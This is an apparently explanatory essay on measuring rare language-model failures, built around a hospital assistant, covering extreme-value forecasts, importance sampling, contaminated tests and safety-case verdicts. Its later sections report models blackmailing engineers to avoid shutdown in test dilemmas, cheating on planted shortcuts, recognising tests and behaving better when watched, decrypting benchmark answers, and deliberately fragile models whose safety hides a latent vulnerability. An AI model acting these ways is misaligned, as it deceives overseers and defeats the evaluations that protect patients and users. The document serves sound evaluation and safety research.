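The worst of 1,000 tested prompts would fail about one time in twenty, so a tester who ran each prompt once might well not see it fail. Among 100,000 prompts, the hospital should expect one that fails about 47% of the time, and there is a 63% chance that at least one fails more often than that.

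Evaluators can also use the fitted line to forecast the share of prompts above a chosen danger level, or the chance of at least one failure when the model answers every prompt once. Jones and colleagues found that the chance of at least one failure can be high even if no single prompt is likely to cause one, because many small probabilities add up.

Jones and colleagues assume that the line is straight. The largest of many draws from a wide range of distributions follows one of three standard patterns, and they chose the Gumbel pattern, in which each extra point of score makes a prompt rarer by the same factor. They support this choice with a loose analogy to how a model's errors shrink during training, so the main evidence for it is how accurate the forecasts were.

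### How accurate the forecasts were

To study misuse, Jones and colleagues tested requests for information about ten dangerous chemicals and nine biological hazards. A version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet without the usual refusals wrote 100,000 prompts for each. For two older Claude models and their base models, the researchers used samples of 100 to 1,000 prompts to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 prompts. At most, a forecast covered 900 times as many prompts as its sample.

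The forecast was within a factor of ten of the truth 72% of the time, and 86% of the time when forecasting from 900 prompts to 90,000. The average error across all forecasts was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. The 28% that missed by more than a factor of ten must therefore have missed by well over a factor of 1,000 on average. But many of the probabilities were tiny, and forecasting 10^−20 instead of 10^−24 makes no practical difference. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores.

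Most of these results are for one fixed sentence, and a model can give the same dangerous information in many other words. In a smaller experiment on Claude 3.5 Haiku, Jones and colleagues sampled 100 to 500 answers per prompt and checked whether a telling keyword appeared anywhere in each answer. The forecasts were off by a factor of about 1.5 on average, but they extended to only 10,000 prompts.

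Jones and colleagues also tested whether a system prompt, the developer's standing instructions to a model, could lead Claude 3.5 Sonnet to choose a power-seeking or self-preserving option in multiple-choice questions. They used about 100,000 system prompts for roles such as sales or medical assistant. Their forecast of the highest probability of choosing such an option was off by 0.05 on average. A developer would most need a forecast when no tested system prompt had made the bad option the more likely one. In those cases, the error was 0.14, compared with 0.18 for the bell curve.

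### The same source instead of similar cases

This method needs no similarity measure because it assumes, as the 3/n bound does, that the untested prompts come from the same distribution as the tested ones. Jones and colleagues varied only the number of prompts. They note that real attackers adapt to the model. The forecast can also fail when different people start using the model.

This assumption is hard for the hospital to meet. If its own staff wrote the 1,000 test prompts, the forecast is for the worst of the next 100,000 prompts that the same staff would write. To forecast the worst of 100,000 patients' questions, the hospital would have to test a random sample of patients' questions. The prompts also have to be independent. If the ten highest scores all come from rewordings of one template, the slope of the line reflects how rewording that template changes the score and contains almost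 no information about other questions.

A less obvious requirement is that the line continues beyond the tested scores. *Forecasting rare language model behaviors*, Anthropic's summary of the study for general readers, compares the method to measuring a lake's temperature at a few shallow depths and predicting how cold it is further down. The comparison also shows how the method could fail, because many lakes have a layer where the temperature suddenly drops, and measurements taken above it give no sign of the change.

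### Why the forecast usually errs high, and when it errs low

In *Training ML Models with Predictable Failures*, Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) worked out mathematically where the errors come from. One source is the fit. The ten highest scores depend partly on luck, which tends to make the fitted line too flat. A flatter line falls to one in n at a higher score. With ten points, the forecast is therefore too high on average even if the true tail is perfectly straight, and the overestimate grows with the length of the forecast. If the true figure at 100,000 prompts were 47%, as in the invented example, a forecast from 1,000 prompts with the average overestimate would give about 67%.

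The forecast also depends on the shape of the tail. It is even higher if very high scores become rare more quickly than the line implies, and lower if they become rare less quickly. Schwarzer and Niekum checked five measurements on real conversations from WildChat, forecasting from 5,000 conversations to 50,000. The forecasts were too high on average for four of the five, including the probability that a small model would begin its reply with an offensive word. For several of these, the cause seems to be that the measurement has a ceiling, such as a maximum length, and the line continues past it.

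An overestimate is usually the safer mistake, but it might lead the hospital to reject an assistant that would have helped its patients. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) compared ways of estimating the probability of one-in-100,000 to one-in-a-billion events in very small models. When underestimates were penalised heavily, a method that tended to overestimate could score better than a more accurate one.

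The dangerous mistake occurs when the tests miss a whole kind of case. Suppose that one patient question in 10,000 includes a pasted discharge letter, and that the assistant misreads the dose in half of those letters. Let ε be the share of such questions, m the number of tests and N the number of questions in use. The chance that the tests contain none and the patients send at least one is

(1 − ε)^m · [1 − (1 − ε)^N] ≈ e^(−mε) · (1 − e^(−Nε)).

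For 1,000 tests and 100,000 questions, this is e^(−0.1) × (1 − e^(−10)), or about 90%. The hospital would then fit its line to ordinary questions only. The line might be perfectly straight and forecast ordinary questions extremely well, while the discharge letters fail far more often than it predicts. Correcting the forecast afterwards would not help, because none of the 1,000 scores depends on the letters.

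With 10,000 tests, the hospital would expect about one letter in its sample, and the forecast would vary widely depending on whether it got none, one or three. With a million tests, it would have about a hundred letters. The ten highest scores would then probably all belong to letters, so the line would describe the tail of the letters' scores.

### Training a model so that its failures are predictable

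Schwarzer and Niekum change the model to make the forecast more accurate. They randomly divide a pool of cases into a small "test" set and a large "deployment" set, forecast the worst deployment case from the test set, and fine-tune the model to reduce the forecast's error. In early attempts, this training often made failures easier to predict by making many of them more likely, so they blocked any training signal that would raise the risk on a case.

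They tried this in two small settings. In one, a language model with 0.6 billion parameters had a one-word password and instructions never to reveal it. Most prompts were moderately clever attempts to extract the password, and about 0.3% were strings that an algorithm had optimised to do so. They used 44 prompts to forecast the worst of 891. After training, the squared error on new passwords was about 60 times smaller (a typical error was about eight times smaller), and the worst leak probability fell by some 40 orders of magnitude. Ordinary safety training made leaks just as unlikely but changed the model's behaviour on other prompts over a hundred times as much. On a model with 8 billion parameters, the squared error shrank by a factor of only 1.4 in three runs, partly because the forecasts were better to begin with.

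In the other setting, a program had to cross an 8-by-8 grid, and about one layout in 650 was full of traps. The squared error fell by a factor of 14, or 52 after a simple statistical correction. With ordinary training, it fell by a factor of 15, or 26 after the correction.

In both settings, the training pool contained the rare kind of case. The passwords in the final test were new, but the optimised attacks were of the same type as those used in training. The remedy can make a known kind of rare failure less severe and easier to forecast, but there is no evidence that it protects against kinds of failure that nobody has collected examples of. It also requires a differentiable risk score, such as the probability of a single word, and a hospital that wants to know whether a page of medical advice is dangerous has no such score.

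### Rare answers to a known prompt

A harmful answer can also be a rare response to a common prompt. If 50,000 patients a year ask what to do about a missed tablet, and the assistant gives dangerous advice once in 10,000 runs, about five patients a year will receive it. Extrapolating over prompts does not help here, because the hospital already has the prompt and needs to estimate a very small f(x) for it.

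Plain sampling quickly requires too many runs to be practical. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2026) makes this point about systems that must be right 99.999% of the time. By the 3/n bound, showing that one prompt meets that standard takes about 300,000 runs without a failure.

Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, reduce the cost by sampling from a deliberately unsafe version of the model. To study harmful requests, they weaken the pattern of activations that controls refusal, so that harmful answers become common. They then weight each harmful answer by how much less likely the original model was to write it:

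estimated f(x) = (1/k) · Σ h(yᵢ) · p(yᵢ) / q(yᵢ).

Here k is the number of sampled answers, h is 1 for a harmful answer and 0 for a safe one, and p and q are the probabilities of that answer under the original model and the unsafe version. Suppose half of 500 answers from the unsafe version are harmful, and the original model was 5,000 times less likely to write each harmful answer. The estimate is then 0.5 × 1/5,000, or one in 10,000. A tester who sampled 500 answers from the original model would see no harmful ones 95% of the time.

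This method, called importance sampling, needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than plain sampling to produce matching estimates on 313 harmful requests and five open models. It also worked for flattery and invented facts in answers to harmless but leading questions, which are closer to what the hospital's patients might ask. None of the five was a reasoning model, and every test used a single message.

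Angell and colleagues also measured how often testing a single answer per request misses harmful ones. Llama 3.1 8B's most likely answer was harmful for 1.6% of the requests, but when they sampled 10,000 answers per request, 74.0% of the requests produced at least one harmful answer. For Olmo 3 7B, the share rose from 0.3% to 17.9%. Some of the increase may come from the automatic judge wrongly labelling answers as harmful, since these errors add up over so many answers.

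An accurate risk estimate for one prompt may not apply to a close rewording. When a language model reworded each request 25 times without trying to break the safeguards, the probability of a harmful answer often changed by several orders of magnitude. For one request about spreading xenophobia, the estimate for Phi-4 rose from about one in a million to 19%. The highest of 25 estimates is partly due to luck, so Angell and colleagues took new samples for 100 requests. In 100 answers to each prompt, Llama 3.1 8B gave at least one harmful answer for 11% of the originals and 61% of the worst rewordings.

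They then used the estimates to predict the worst case among unseen prompts. If a share F of the tested prompts have a failure probability of at most τ, the chance that at least one of n new prompts has a higher failure probability is 1 − F^n. With F = 99.9% and n = 1,000, that is 63%. The predictions were close, but the random split put rewordings of the same request in both the tested and unseen sets, which makes prediction easier. The calculation also assigns zero probability to anything worse than the worst tested prompt, so forecasts far beyond the tests still need a tail fitted to the results. The two methods could work well together, with importance sampling supplying the elicitation probabilities that Jones and colleagues found too computationally demanding to sample.

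Pernice and Aranguri (2026), in *Predicting rare LLM failures with 30× fewer rollouts*, estimate a single prompt's failure probability in another way. They blend the model with a less safe version of it in varying proportions, measure how often the blends comply with a harmful request, and extrapolate to the original model. If a blend with 40% of the original complies 10% of the time and one with 60% complies 1% of the time, extrapolating gives a rate of one in 10,000 for the original. On a model with 4 billion parameters, the method needed up to 30 times fewer runs than plain sampling to identify which apparently safe prompts would fail at least once in 100,000 runs. This tested how well the method ranks prompts, so the estimated rates could still be too high or too low.

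A reader's comment on their post describes how the estimate can be far too low. Suppose the original model calls a user a "numbskull" once in a million runs and a "buffoon" once in 100,000, while the less safe version only says "numbskull". Blending in more of the less safe version makes only "numbskull" more common, so the extrapolation gives a rate of one in a million, when the true rate of insults is eleven times higher. The discharge letter example has the same problem, except that the estimate there misses a kind of prompt rather than a kind of answer.

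### Which method to use, and when to distrust it

| What the hospital wants to know | Method | Reasons to distrust the result |
|---|---|---|
| How often the assistant fails on average | Random sample of real questions, with the 3/n bound | The prompts are not a random sample of use |
| How dangerous the worst of many untested prompts will be | Extreme value forecast from the highest elicitation probabilities | The top scores bend away from the line, or the forecast changes a lot with the number of points used |
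| How often one known prompt gets a harmful answer | Plain sampling if failures are fairly common, otherwise importance sampling or blending | The estimate is exactly zero, one or two answers supply most of it, or the unsafe version fails in different ways |

The quickest check on an extreme value forecast is to repeat it with the top 5, 20 and 50 scores. If the tail is straight, adding points should make the forecast steadier. If the forecast keeps rising or falling as points are added, the tail is probably curved or a mixture of different kinds of case. In one of Schwarzer and Niekum's WildChat measurements, using 500 points instead of 10 made the average overestimate about six times as large.

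The hospital can also fit the line to 300 of its 3,000 prompts, keeping prompts from the same template on the same side of the split, and compare the forecast with the actual worst case among the other 2,700. Repeating this with different splits shows how much the result depends on which prompts are chosen. If the forecasts vary widely, some of the small samples may contain a rare, dangerous kind of prompt that others lack.

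An estimate of zero often means only that the search found no failures. Angell and colleagues' method gave Qwen 2.5 7B a failure probability of exactly zero on a request about demeaning someone because of their gender, and 14% on a rewording of it. A zero also has no usable score in the extreme value method, because −ln 0 is infinite. If fewer than ten of the hospital's prompts ever fail in repeated sampling, the hospital cannot fit the line. It would have to ask the developer for importance-sampling estimates, which require access to the model's weights.

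None of these checks can detect a kind of question that is missing from all 3,000 prompts. To find the discharge letters, somebody has to look at what patients send, or think of the letters and test them separately.

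## When near neighbours of safe cases are unsafe

Suppose the hospital has now tested discharge letters too, and its similarity measure has predicted the results of hidden groups well. Even then, a patient's question very close to a safe tested one can be dangerous. Five conditions make this likely, and most leave signs an evaluator can look for.

### People who keep asking until the answer changes

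The patient who wants to double her dose may not accept the assistant's first answer, and may keep rewording her question until it says yes. If each rewording has an independent 1% chance of getting a dangerous yes, her chance of getting one within ten attempts is 1 − 0.99^10, or about 9.6%. The hospital's test of rewordings would correctly measure a failure rate of 1% per attempt, but her risk is higher because she keeps asking until she gets a yes.

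Suppose one wording in 100,000 fails. A test of 3,000 random wordings would miss all the failing ones 97% of the time, and a person guessing at random would need about 69,000 attempts for an even chance of finding one. Someone who learns from each refusal can find one in far fewer attempts. If each reply let them rule out half of the remaining wordings, 17 replies would be enough, because 2^17 is 131,072, which is more than 100,000. Real replies are seldom that informative, but even a little information shortens the search considerably.

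Jiang, Gjølbye and colleagues (2026), in *When Behavioral Safety Evaluation Fails*, show how much a chosen neighbour can differ from a random one. They slightly altered the activations of three small, deliberately fragile models while the models processed harmful requests. Alterations that a program had optimised to get a harmful answer succeeded on 54% to 86% of the requests, while random alterations of the same size succeeded on at most 12%. One reason is that in a layer with 2,500 activations, a random alteration typically has only 1/√2,500, or one fiftieth, of its length in any particular direction. A tester could therefore try a great many random alterations and learn little about the one direction that matters. These percentages do not apply to prompts, because patients can change only words, but a random set of rewordings can similarly miss a rare dangerous combination.

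The hospital can check its logs for signs of searching. If people are only repeating themselves, a patient's tenth attempt should be no more likely than a first attempt to get a dangerous answer. It should even be a little less likely, because patients with easy cases succeed early and stop. If the failure rate rises with the number of attempts, people are learning.

A defender of the inference can reply that the claim was only about ordinary use, which is fair if the hospital says so and few of its patients search. The defender can also make a claim about search that states a maximum number of attempts, like Gray Swan's limit of 15. The hospital can then enforce a limit. If it passes a patient to a pharmacist after she has asked three versions of the same dose question, her chance of getting a dangerous yes falls from 9.6% to 3%. This works less well against a determined attacker, who can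 practise on the same model somewhere else.

### Tests that have become training material

Suppose patients might ask 10,000 different dose questions, and the model fails 5% of them. The hospital tests a random 100, finds five failures and reports them to the developer, who trains the model on those 100 questions until it passes them all. The hospital retests the same 100, sees no failures, and calculates from the 3/n bound that the model fails fewer than 3% of dose questions. If the training changed only the answers to those 100 questions, the model still fails 495 of the 10,000, or 4.95%. If the training taught it a general lesson, the failure rate may be close to zero. The retest would give the same result in both cases, because the 100 questions stopped being a random sample once the developer trained the model on them.

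*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) compared narrow and broad training on older Claude models. The test consists of fictional dilemmas in which the model can, for example, blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down. Training Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 similar dilemmas in which the AI always behaved well reduced its rate of misbehaviour on the test only from 22% to 15%. The rate fell to about 3% when the example answers also reasoned about ethics, and to about 1% with nearly three times as much of this data. But training on dilemmas like those in the test did not reduce misbehaviour in separate automated audits, which cover many other situations.

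Kutasov and colleagues then tried conversations in which a user faces an ethical dilemma and the model only gives advice. These conversations are much less like the test, yet they produced the same improvement on it with one twenty-eighth of the data, and the resulting model did best overall on an older version of the audit. An evaluator who saw only the test scores could not have told the two kinds of training apart. The same thing happened with a released model. Anthropic had trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on dilemmas like those in the test, and its blackmail rate was near zero, but in situations far from that training it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5. The two models differ in other ways, so this comparison is weaker evidence than the experiments.

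It is still unclear how far broad training carries over. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writes that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reports that training a model on documents about badly behaved AIs, before its final stages of training, made it behave worse in settings close to those documents. The effect mostly disappeared after later training in reasoning and did not show up in more realistic tests. Documents about well-behaved AIs also made little difference in the realistic tests. Kutasov and colleagues, by contrast, found that training on documents about Claude's constitution and stories about admirable AIs cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. The two groups used different models, documents and tests, so both results may well be right.

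A public test prompt can also make a model look worse than it is. In a well-known scenario from 2024, a model comes under pressure to trade on inside information and should refuse. Experiments published in January 2026 tested several models on this prompt and 200 rewordings of it, with 100 runs of each version per model. Llama 3 failed in more than 85% of runs of the exact published prompt, but in only about 1% of runs of much shorter versions. Claude Sonnet 4 never failed on any version. The experimenters suspect that the published prompt had entered the training data, but they did not show this. Rewordings about as long as the original also raised the failure rate, so length may be part of the explanation.

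The hospital can detect the problem by having people who have never seen the tests write new prompts. If 1% of the old prompts fail, 300 new ones should produce about three failures, and eight or more would occur by chance only about 1% of the time. The new prompts might be harder, so the hospital should also run both sets on a model trained before the tests were public. Kutasov and colleagues chose their models partly because both had finished their main training before Anthropic published the dilemmas.

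Training against tests does not always produce a narrow fix. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, had AI agents develop training methods that improved several safety benchmarks at once. Across ten kinds of failure, the best methods also worked on a benchmark the agents had not trained against, in multi-turn audits, and on models up to 4.7 times larger. A developer with results like these has a good answer to the objection that its fix is narrow. The hospital can check that answer by withholding some of its prompts from the developer. It should withhold whole kinds of question, as in a held-out group test.

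### Models that recognise a test

A model can exploit some test leaks without being trained on the leaked answers. BrowseComp tests how well models find obscure facts on the web, where papers and blog posts contain some of its answers. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* (2026) describes cases in which the model identified the test and decrypted the answers. Its correct answers in those cases don't measure how well it finds obscure facts for a user.

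Recognition matters even when there are no answers to find. Suppose the hospital's assistant recognises 90% of test prompts as tests and mistakes 5% of real questions for tests. It fails on 0.1% of the questions it takes for tests and on 2% of the rest. The hospital would then measure a failure rate of

0.9 × 0.1% + 0.1 × 2% = 0.29%,

while its patients would experience

0.05 × 0.1% + 0.95 × 2% = 1.9%,

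more than six times as much. Running more tests would only measure the 0.29% more precisely.

Current models can often tell tests from real use when asked. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) showed 12 models 746 records and asked which came from tests and which from real use. The AUC ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, where 0.5 is chance. Claude Opus 4.6 scored highest, and the newest model did best in each of the three commercial families. Models may not consider the question unless asked, so Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues treat these figures as an upper limit on what models notice for themselves. This interpretation assumes the models answered honestly, which nobody has checked.

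Models' activations give some idea of how often they notice, unprompted, that they are being tested. According to *The Evaluation Differential* (2026), Anthropic found internal signs of test recognition on about 26% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, in 16% of a test of destructive coding, and in fewer than 1% of real conversations. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) found that a simple probe could separate test prompts from real ones in all six models it studied. It also mentions an outside evaluator who declined to assess a frontier model's alignment because the model so often said it was being tested.

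There is less evidence that recognising a test changes a model's behaviour, and it is newer. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) examines the safety report for Claude Mythos 5.2, released in November 2026. Anthropic's investigators looked inside the model during its behavioural audits, and a judge scored how strongly any awareness of a test was connected to what the model did. The judge linked that awareness to a concrete choice in 43% of the audit records, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. cheema objects that the report hardly estimates whether those choices became better or worse, or by how much. Readers therefore know that the audit results need correcting, but not by how much.

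peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, measured the change in one case. Fable 5.2 is the same underlying model as Mythos 5.2, with stronger safeguards. In a task with a planted shortcut, it cheated in 34% of runs. After peralice added a sentence saying that the task was part of a benchmark that measures agents' behaviour, it cheated in 7%. The same sentence barely affected the earlier Fable 5.1, which went from 57% to 53%. This was a few days' work on a single task, and peralice calls it very tentative. The added sentence may also have worked as a reminder to behave, which a model could obey without changing its mind about whether the task was real. To separate the two explanations, a tester could add a sentence that asks for honest work but does not mention a benchmark.

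A model that decides a scenario is simulated may also do something harmful because it expects no consequences, in which case the test overstates the danger. Recognition can also make developers' fixes look more effective than they are. *The Evaluation Differential* points out that when OpenAI trained models not to scheme, the models acted covertly less often in tests but became more aware of their situation, so part of the apparent improvement may have come from the models recognising the tests.

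The hospital can check its own assistant by running the same prompts with and without cues that they are tests, such as tidy formatting or an obviously invented patient. If the failure rate changes, the tests are a poor guide. If it doesn't, recognition may be harmless, since it doesn't distort the results of a model that behaves the same way in both settings. A developer can run a stronger check by altering the activations associated with test recognition, which earlier studies have found changes how safely a model behaves.

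The best answer for a defender is to test on real conversations, as OpenAI does when it has a new model continue chats from the previous one. Even this leaves signs that the conversation is a test. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues found that how much a conversation looked like a test depended partly on which model had written the earlier replies, and that the difference remained after they removed and regenerated the last nine messages. The hospital might do best with a pilot in which a pharmacist checks every answer before a patient sees it, because the questions would be real.

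### The same answers from different internals

Two models can give the same safe answers on every test and still differ in how close they are to giving unsafe ones. Jiang and colleagues use the term "audit gap" for the difference between what such tests certify and what a direct intervention on the model can bring out. They built models with this gap to show that it can exist.

They started with three small open models that had ordinary safety training, and made a harmful version of each by training it on harmful answers. They then calculated the average difference between the two versions' activations on harmful requests, at one layer in the middle of the network. This gave them a direction from "safe" to "harmful". They used a fixed step in that direction as a nudge. Its length was 6% of the activations' usual size.

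Finally they trained a third version, the altered model, to refuse harmful requests without the nudge but comply with them when nudged. Without the nudge, it had to answer other requests as the original did. The training also pulled its activations in the middle layers towards those of the harmful version, while its answers stayed safe.

Ordinary tests could not tell the altered models from the originals. Both refused nearly all direct harmful requests, and jailbreaks worked better on one altered model and worse on another. A probe that Jiang and colleagues had trained on the original's activations, to distinguish refusals from harmful answers, did almost perfectly on both. The differences appeared only when they intervened:

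| Measurement (original → altered model) | Gemma 2 2B | Llama 3.2 3B | Qwen 2.5 3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful answers to direct requests | 0% → 0% | 2% → 0% | 13% → 5% |
| Harmful answers after an optimised push | 3% → 54% | 9% → 86% | 48% → 82% |
| Harmful answers after a push in the known direction | 0% → 96% | 8% → 83% | 17% → 88% |
| Latent Vulnerability Score | 0.22 → 0.56 | 0.23 → 0.71 | 0.08 → 0.22 |
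| Steps of harmful training until 80% compliance | 10 → 5 | 16.7 → 5 | 25 → 5 |

The optimised push in the second row was as large as the nudge, but the program that searched for it did not know the nudge's direction. This makes it better evidence than the third row, which uses almost the same push as the training did. The Latent Vulnerability Score measures how much safety the model loses for a push of a given size. If S is an automatic score for how harmless an answer is, y the answer before the push, y′ the answer after it and δ the push, then

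score = max(S(y) − S(y′), 0) / (log(1 + ‖δ‖) + 0.0001),

and the table gives the median over many prompts. For Qwen, the difference in this score was small enough to be due to chance.

A hospital's patients cannot push activations, and Jiang and colleagues do not claim that prompts alone are enough to exploit the gap. But their automatic search for prompts got harmful answers to 52% of 25 requests from the altered Llama model and 16% from the original. The samples are small, but they suggest that the fragile model also has more unsafe prompts near its safe ones. The training result matters more to a hospital that wants to adapt an open model to its own records, although Jiang and colleagues trained only on harmful examples, and ordinary medical letters might do no damage.

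Nobody has shown that normal training produces models like these. When Jiang and colleagues ran their interventions on four released models with safety training, none showed a large gap. The clearest sign of one was in Qwen2.5-7B, which complied with 16 of 60 harmful requests after a push in the harmful direction and 8 of 60 after a random one. A milder kind of hidden difference can occur without any attempt to make a model fragile. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) gave two models identical final training in good behaviour, but the models generalised to different values because they had earlier been trained on different documents about how they should behave.

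An evaluator with access to the activations can look for the gap by comparing directed pushes with random ones of the same size, and by using a trusted model as a reference. The hospital probably has no such access, and its test results would not reveal the gap, so it can only ask the developer for these measurements.

The hospital can also fall back on testing questions drawn at random from real use. The 3/n bound on the average failure rate then holds whatever is happening inside the model, as long as the model and its use stay the same. The audit gap undermines claims that go beyond that sample to unusual questions, attackers or a later version of the model.

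### Two hundred steps that each look safe

The hospital might later let the assistant manage repeat prescriptions by itself. One such task could take 200 steps, such as opening a record, checking for interactions and updating an order. Each step resembles one that the assistant has handled correctly in tests 99.9% of the time. If the steps are independent, the chance that all 200 succeed is

0.999^200 ≈ 82%,

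so nearly one task in five contains a failure. Every single step is as safe as its tested neighbour. The task as a whole has no tested neighbour at all.

Steps in the same task are seldom independent, but dependence makes things much worse only if it also raises the failure rate of the steps. Suppose the average rate stays at 0.1% per step, but all the failures occur in the 1% of tasks that involve a confusing record, where each step fails 10% of the time. Almost all of those tasks fail and the rest succeed, so the assistant completes about 99% of tasks safely, compared with 82% if steps were independent. In the worst arrangement, no two failures fall in the same task, and 200 × 0.1% = 20% of tasks fail. The success rate therefore cannot fall below 80% as long as the average failure rate per step is 0.1%.

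The 0.1% failure rate comes from tests that started afresh, but step 150 of a real task depends on what happened in the first 149. Suppose each step has a 0.5% chance of introducing a small slip that is harmless at the time, such as noting the wrong tablet strength. After a slip, each later step fails 1% of the time instead of 0.1%. The chance of completing all 200 steps safely is then only about 51%. Tests of single steps would never reveal this, because none of them begins with a slip already in the notes. Short trials missed fialuridine's harm for a similar reason.

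A task can fail even when every step passes. If the assistant approves one extra tablet on each of five days, each approval may respect the daily limit while the total exceeds the weekly one. A judge who examines the steps one at a time would miss the weekly excess.

The hospital can detect accumulating errors by running complete tasks and plotting the failure rate against the step number. If the steps are independent, the line should be flat. If step 190 fails more often than step 10, either errors are building up or later steps are harder. The hospital can check which by giving the assistant some of those later steps with a clean record. There is some reason to expect a rise, since the failures in Saban's study were concentrated in long conversations.

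A defender of single-step tests could require a much lower failure rate per step. To be 95% confident that at least 95% of tasks succeed, the hospital would need about 11,700 independent single-step tests without a failure, and would still have to assume that a step in a long task is no riskier than one in a test. Running 59 complete tasks without a failure would support the same conclusion with almost the same number of steps (11,800), and without any assumption about how the steps depend on each other. The 59 would have to be a random sample of real tasks, and the judge would have to examine each one as a whole.

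The hospital can also redesign the task so that fewer steps depend on each other. If a pharmacist corrects the assistant's notes every 20 steps, no slip lasts longer than that, and the success rate in the example with slips rises from 51% to about 76%.

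## Writing the verdict and keeping it valid as the system changes

The hospital now has to turn its test results, similarity measure and list of reasons for doubt into a verdict that somebody else can check. The verdict has to specify which questions and which version of the assistant it covers, and what would show that it no longer holds. "The assistant is safe for patients" is too vague because it leaves out all of these.

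### Seven parts of a written verdict

Suppose the hospital has tested its assistant on 150 groups of tasks, such as questions about missed tablets or about preparing for a scan. The asthma clinic now wants to use it for questions about inhalers, a group that nobody has tested. The written argument could look like this:

| Part | What the hospital might write |
|---|---|
| Claim | Fewer than 1% of answers are unsafe, averaged over the questions patients send |
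| Target set | Inhaler questions from the clinic's adult patients, in English or Portuguese, answered by version 4 of the assistant |
| Similarity relied on | The average failure rate of the ten nearest tested questions, in an embedding chosen before anyone saw the results |
| Evidence that it tracks safety | The held-out group test, with every group it got wrong |
| Known differences | Patients may be short of breath as they type, and many questions are about technique, not doses |
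| Direct checks | 300 new inhaler questions, who wrote and judged them, and how many answers failed |
| Conditions that withdraw the verdict | A new model version, a new tool, a serious injury or near miss, or too many failures in the monthly audit |

For each known difference, the hospital needs a test or a reason to think it is harmless. The hospital should write the last row before release, because afterwards it will be tempted to dismiss each failure as an exception.

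### How confident the reader should be

A document like this is a small safety case, and its writer has to choose how much to claim. Barrett and colleagues describe the trade-off between the strength of a claim and the confidence one can have in it. The hospital could claim with little confidence that the assistant poses no danger to asthma patients, or with much more confidence that fewer than 1% of its answers are unsafe. If the reader needs a probability, the writer should make it part of the claim and argue for it.

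Barrett and colleagues call a reason to doubt the argument a defeater. They recommend that people from outside the company be explicitly assigned to look for defeaters. The developer then ranks the doubts by how much damage they would do, how likely they are to be right and how much effort they would take to settle. The hospital can find out with fifty new prompts whether breathlessness changes how patients write. It is much harder to find out whether the assistant recognises tests, but if it does, that could undermine every result.

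In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) make a different criticism from Barrett and colleagues (2025). They argue that safety cases for advanced AI concentrate too much on the moment of release. Aircraft are safe to fly because engineers reduced the dangers at every stage of design, not just because test flights ended without a crash. A safety case should therefore begin with development and continue until the system is retired. Otherwise it can become "paper safety", a document that merely approves a decision already made.

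The inhaler argument is open to this criticism because it rests mostly on tests that found nothing wrong. The hospital cannot change how the developer trained the model, but it can make other design decisions. It could, for example, send anyone who mentions trouble breathing straight to an emergency number before the model answers. That would protect some patients even if the similarity measure is useless. The two papers are compatible, because even when 95% confidence is well founded at release, people still need a process for noticing when the reasons for it no longer hold.

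### Three possible decisions

The hospital can apply the verdict to the new group as it stands, confirm it first with a smaller test on a random sample of new cases, or repeat the whole test programme. The whole programme includes rewordings, long conversations and attempts to provoke failures. *The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations* (2026) finds a similar graduated approach in European rules for advanced models, where the results of lighter tests determine whether a developer must do more.

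The choice should depend on how often the similarity measure has been wrong and how much harm a bad answer could do. At 20,000 questions a year, a 1% failure rate means 200 bad answers. That is tolerable if they cause visitors to get lost on the way to the car park, but not if they cause patients to take overdoses. In this table, the miss rate is the upper end of the 95% interval for the share of hidden groups that failed more often than predicted. An open difference is a known difference that the hospital has neither tested nor explained.

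| Worst likely result | Carry over | Carry over after a confirming test | Test afresh |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inconvenience | Miss rate below 20%, no open difference | Miss rate below 50%, 60 clean cases | Anything else |
| Injury that treatment can reverse | Miss rate below 5%, no open difference | Miss rate below 20%, no open difference, 300 clean cases | Anything else |
| Death or permanent injury | Never | Miss rate below 5%, no open difference, evidence of a shared cause, 3,000 clean cases | Anything else |

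The numbers of clean cases come from the 3/n bound and correspond to failure rates of 5%, 1% and 0.1%. The other thresholds are illustrative. A miss rate below 5% is hard to meet, since it allows at most two misses in 150 groups. Feakins and colleagues object to turning safety cases into fixed standards, because a good argument depends on its setting. The hospital should therefore treat such a table as a default, justify its own numbers, and fix them before it sees the results.

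### The inhaler questions, worked through

In the held-out group test, the hospital predicted a failure rate below 1% for each of the 150 groups, but 12 failed more often than that. The observed share of misses is 8%, with an exact 95% interval from 4.2% to 13.6%. If the true share were 4.2%, there would be a 2.5% chance of 12 or more misses, and if it were 13.6%, there would be a 2.5% chance of 12 or fewer.

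This interval may be too narrow if many of the groups are closely related, such as ten kinds of blood pressure tablet. The count of 12 is also uncertain, because the hospital only estimated each group's failure rate. With 300 cases per group, a group that really fails 1.5% of the time has about a one in three chance of showing a failure rate of 1% or less.

Suppose the worst likely result of a bad inhaler answer is an attack that the clinic can treat, and that the hospital has tested the known differences. The miss rate of 13.6% is too high to carry the verdict over directly, but low enough for a confirming test. The assistant has no inhaler conversations to sample, so staff take 300 random questions from the clinic's emails and telephone notes. They run each question once, and no answer fails.

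By the 3/n bound, the hospital can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate on inhaler questions is below 1%, without using the other 150 groups.

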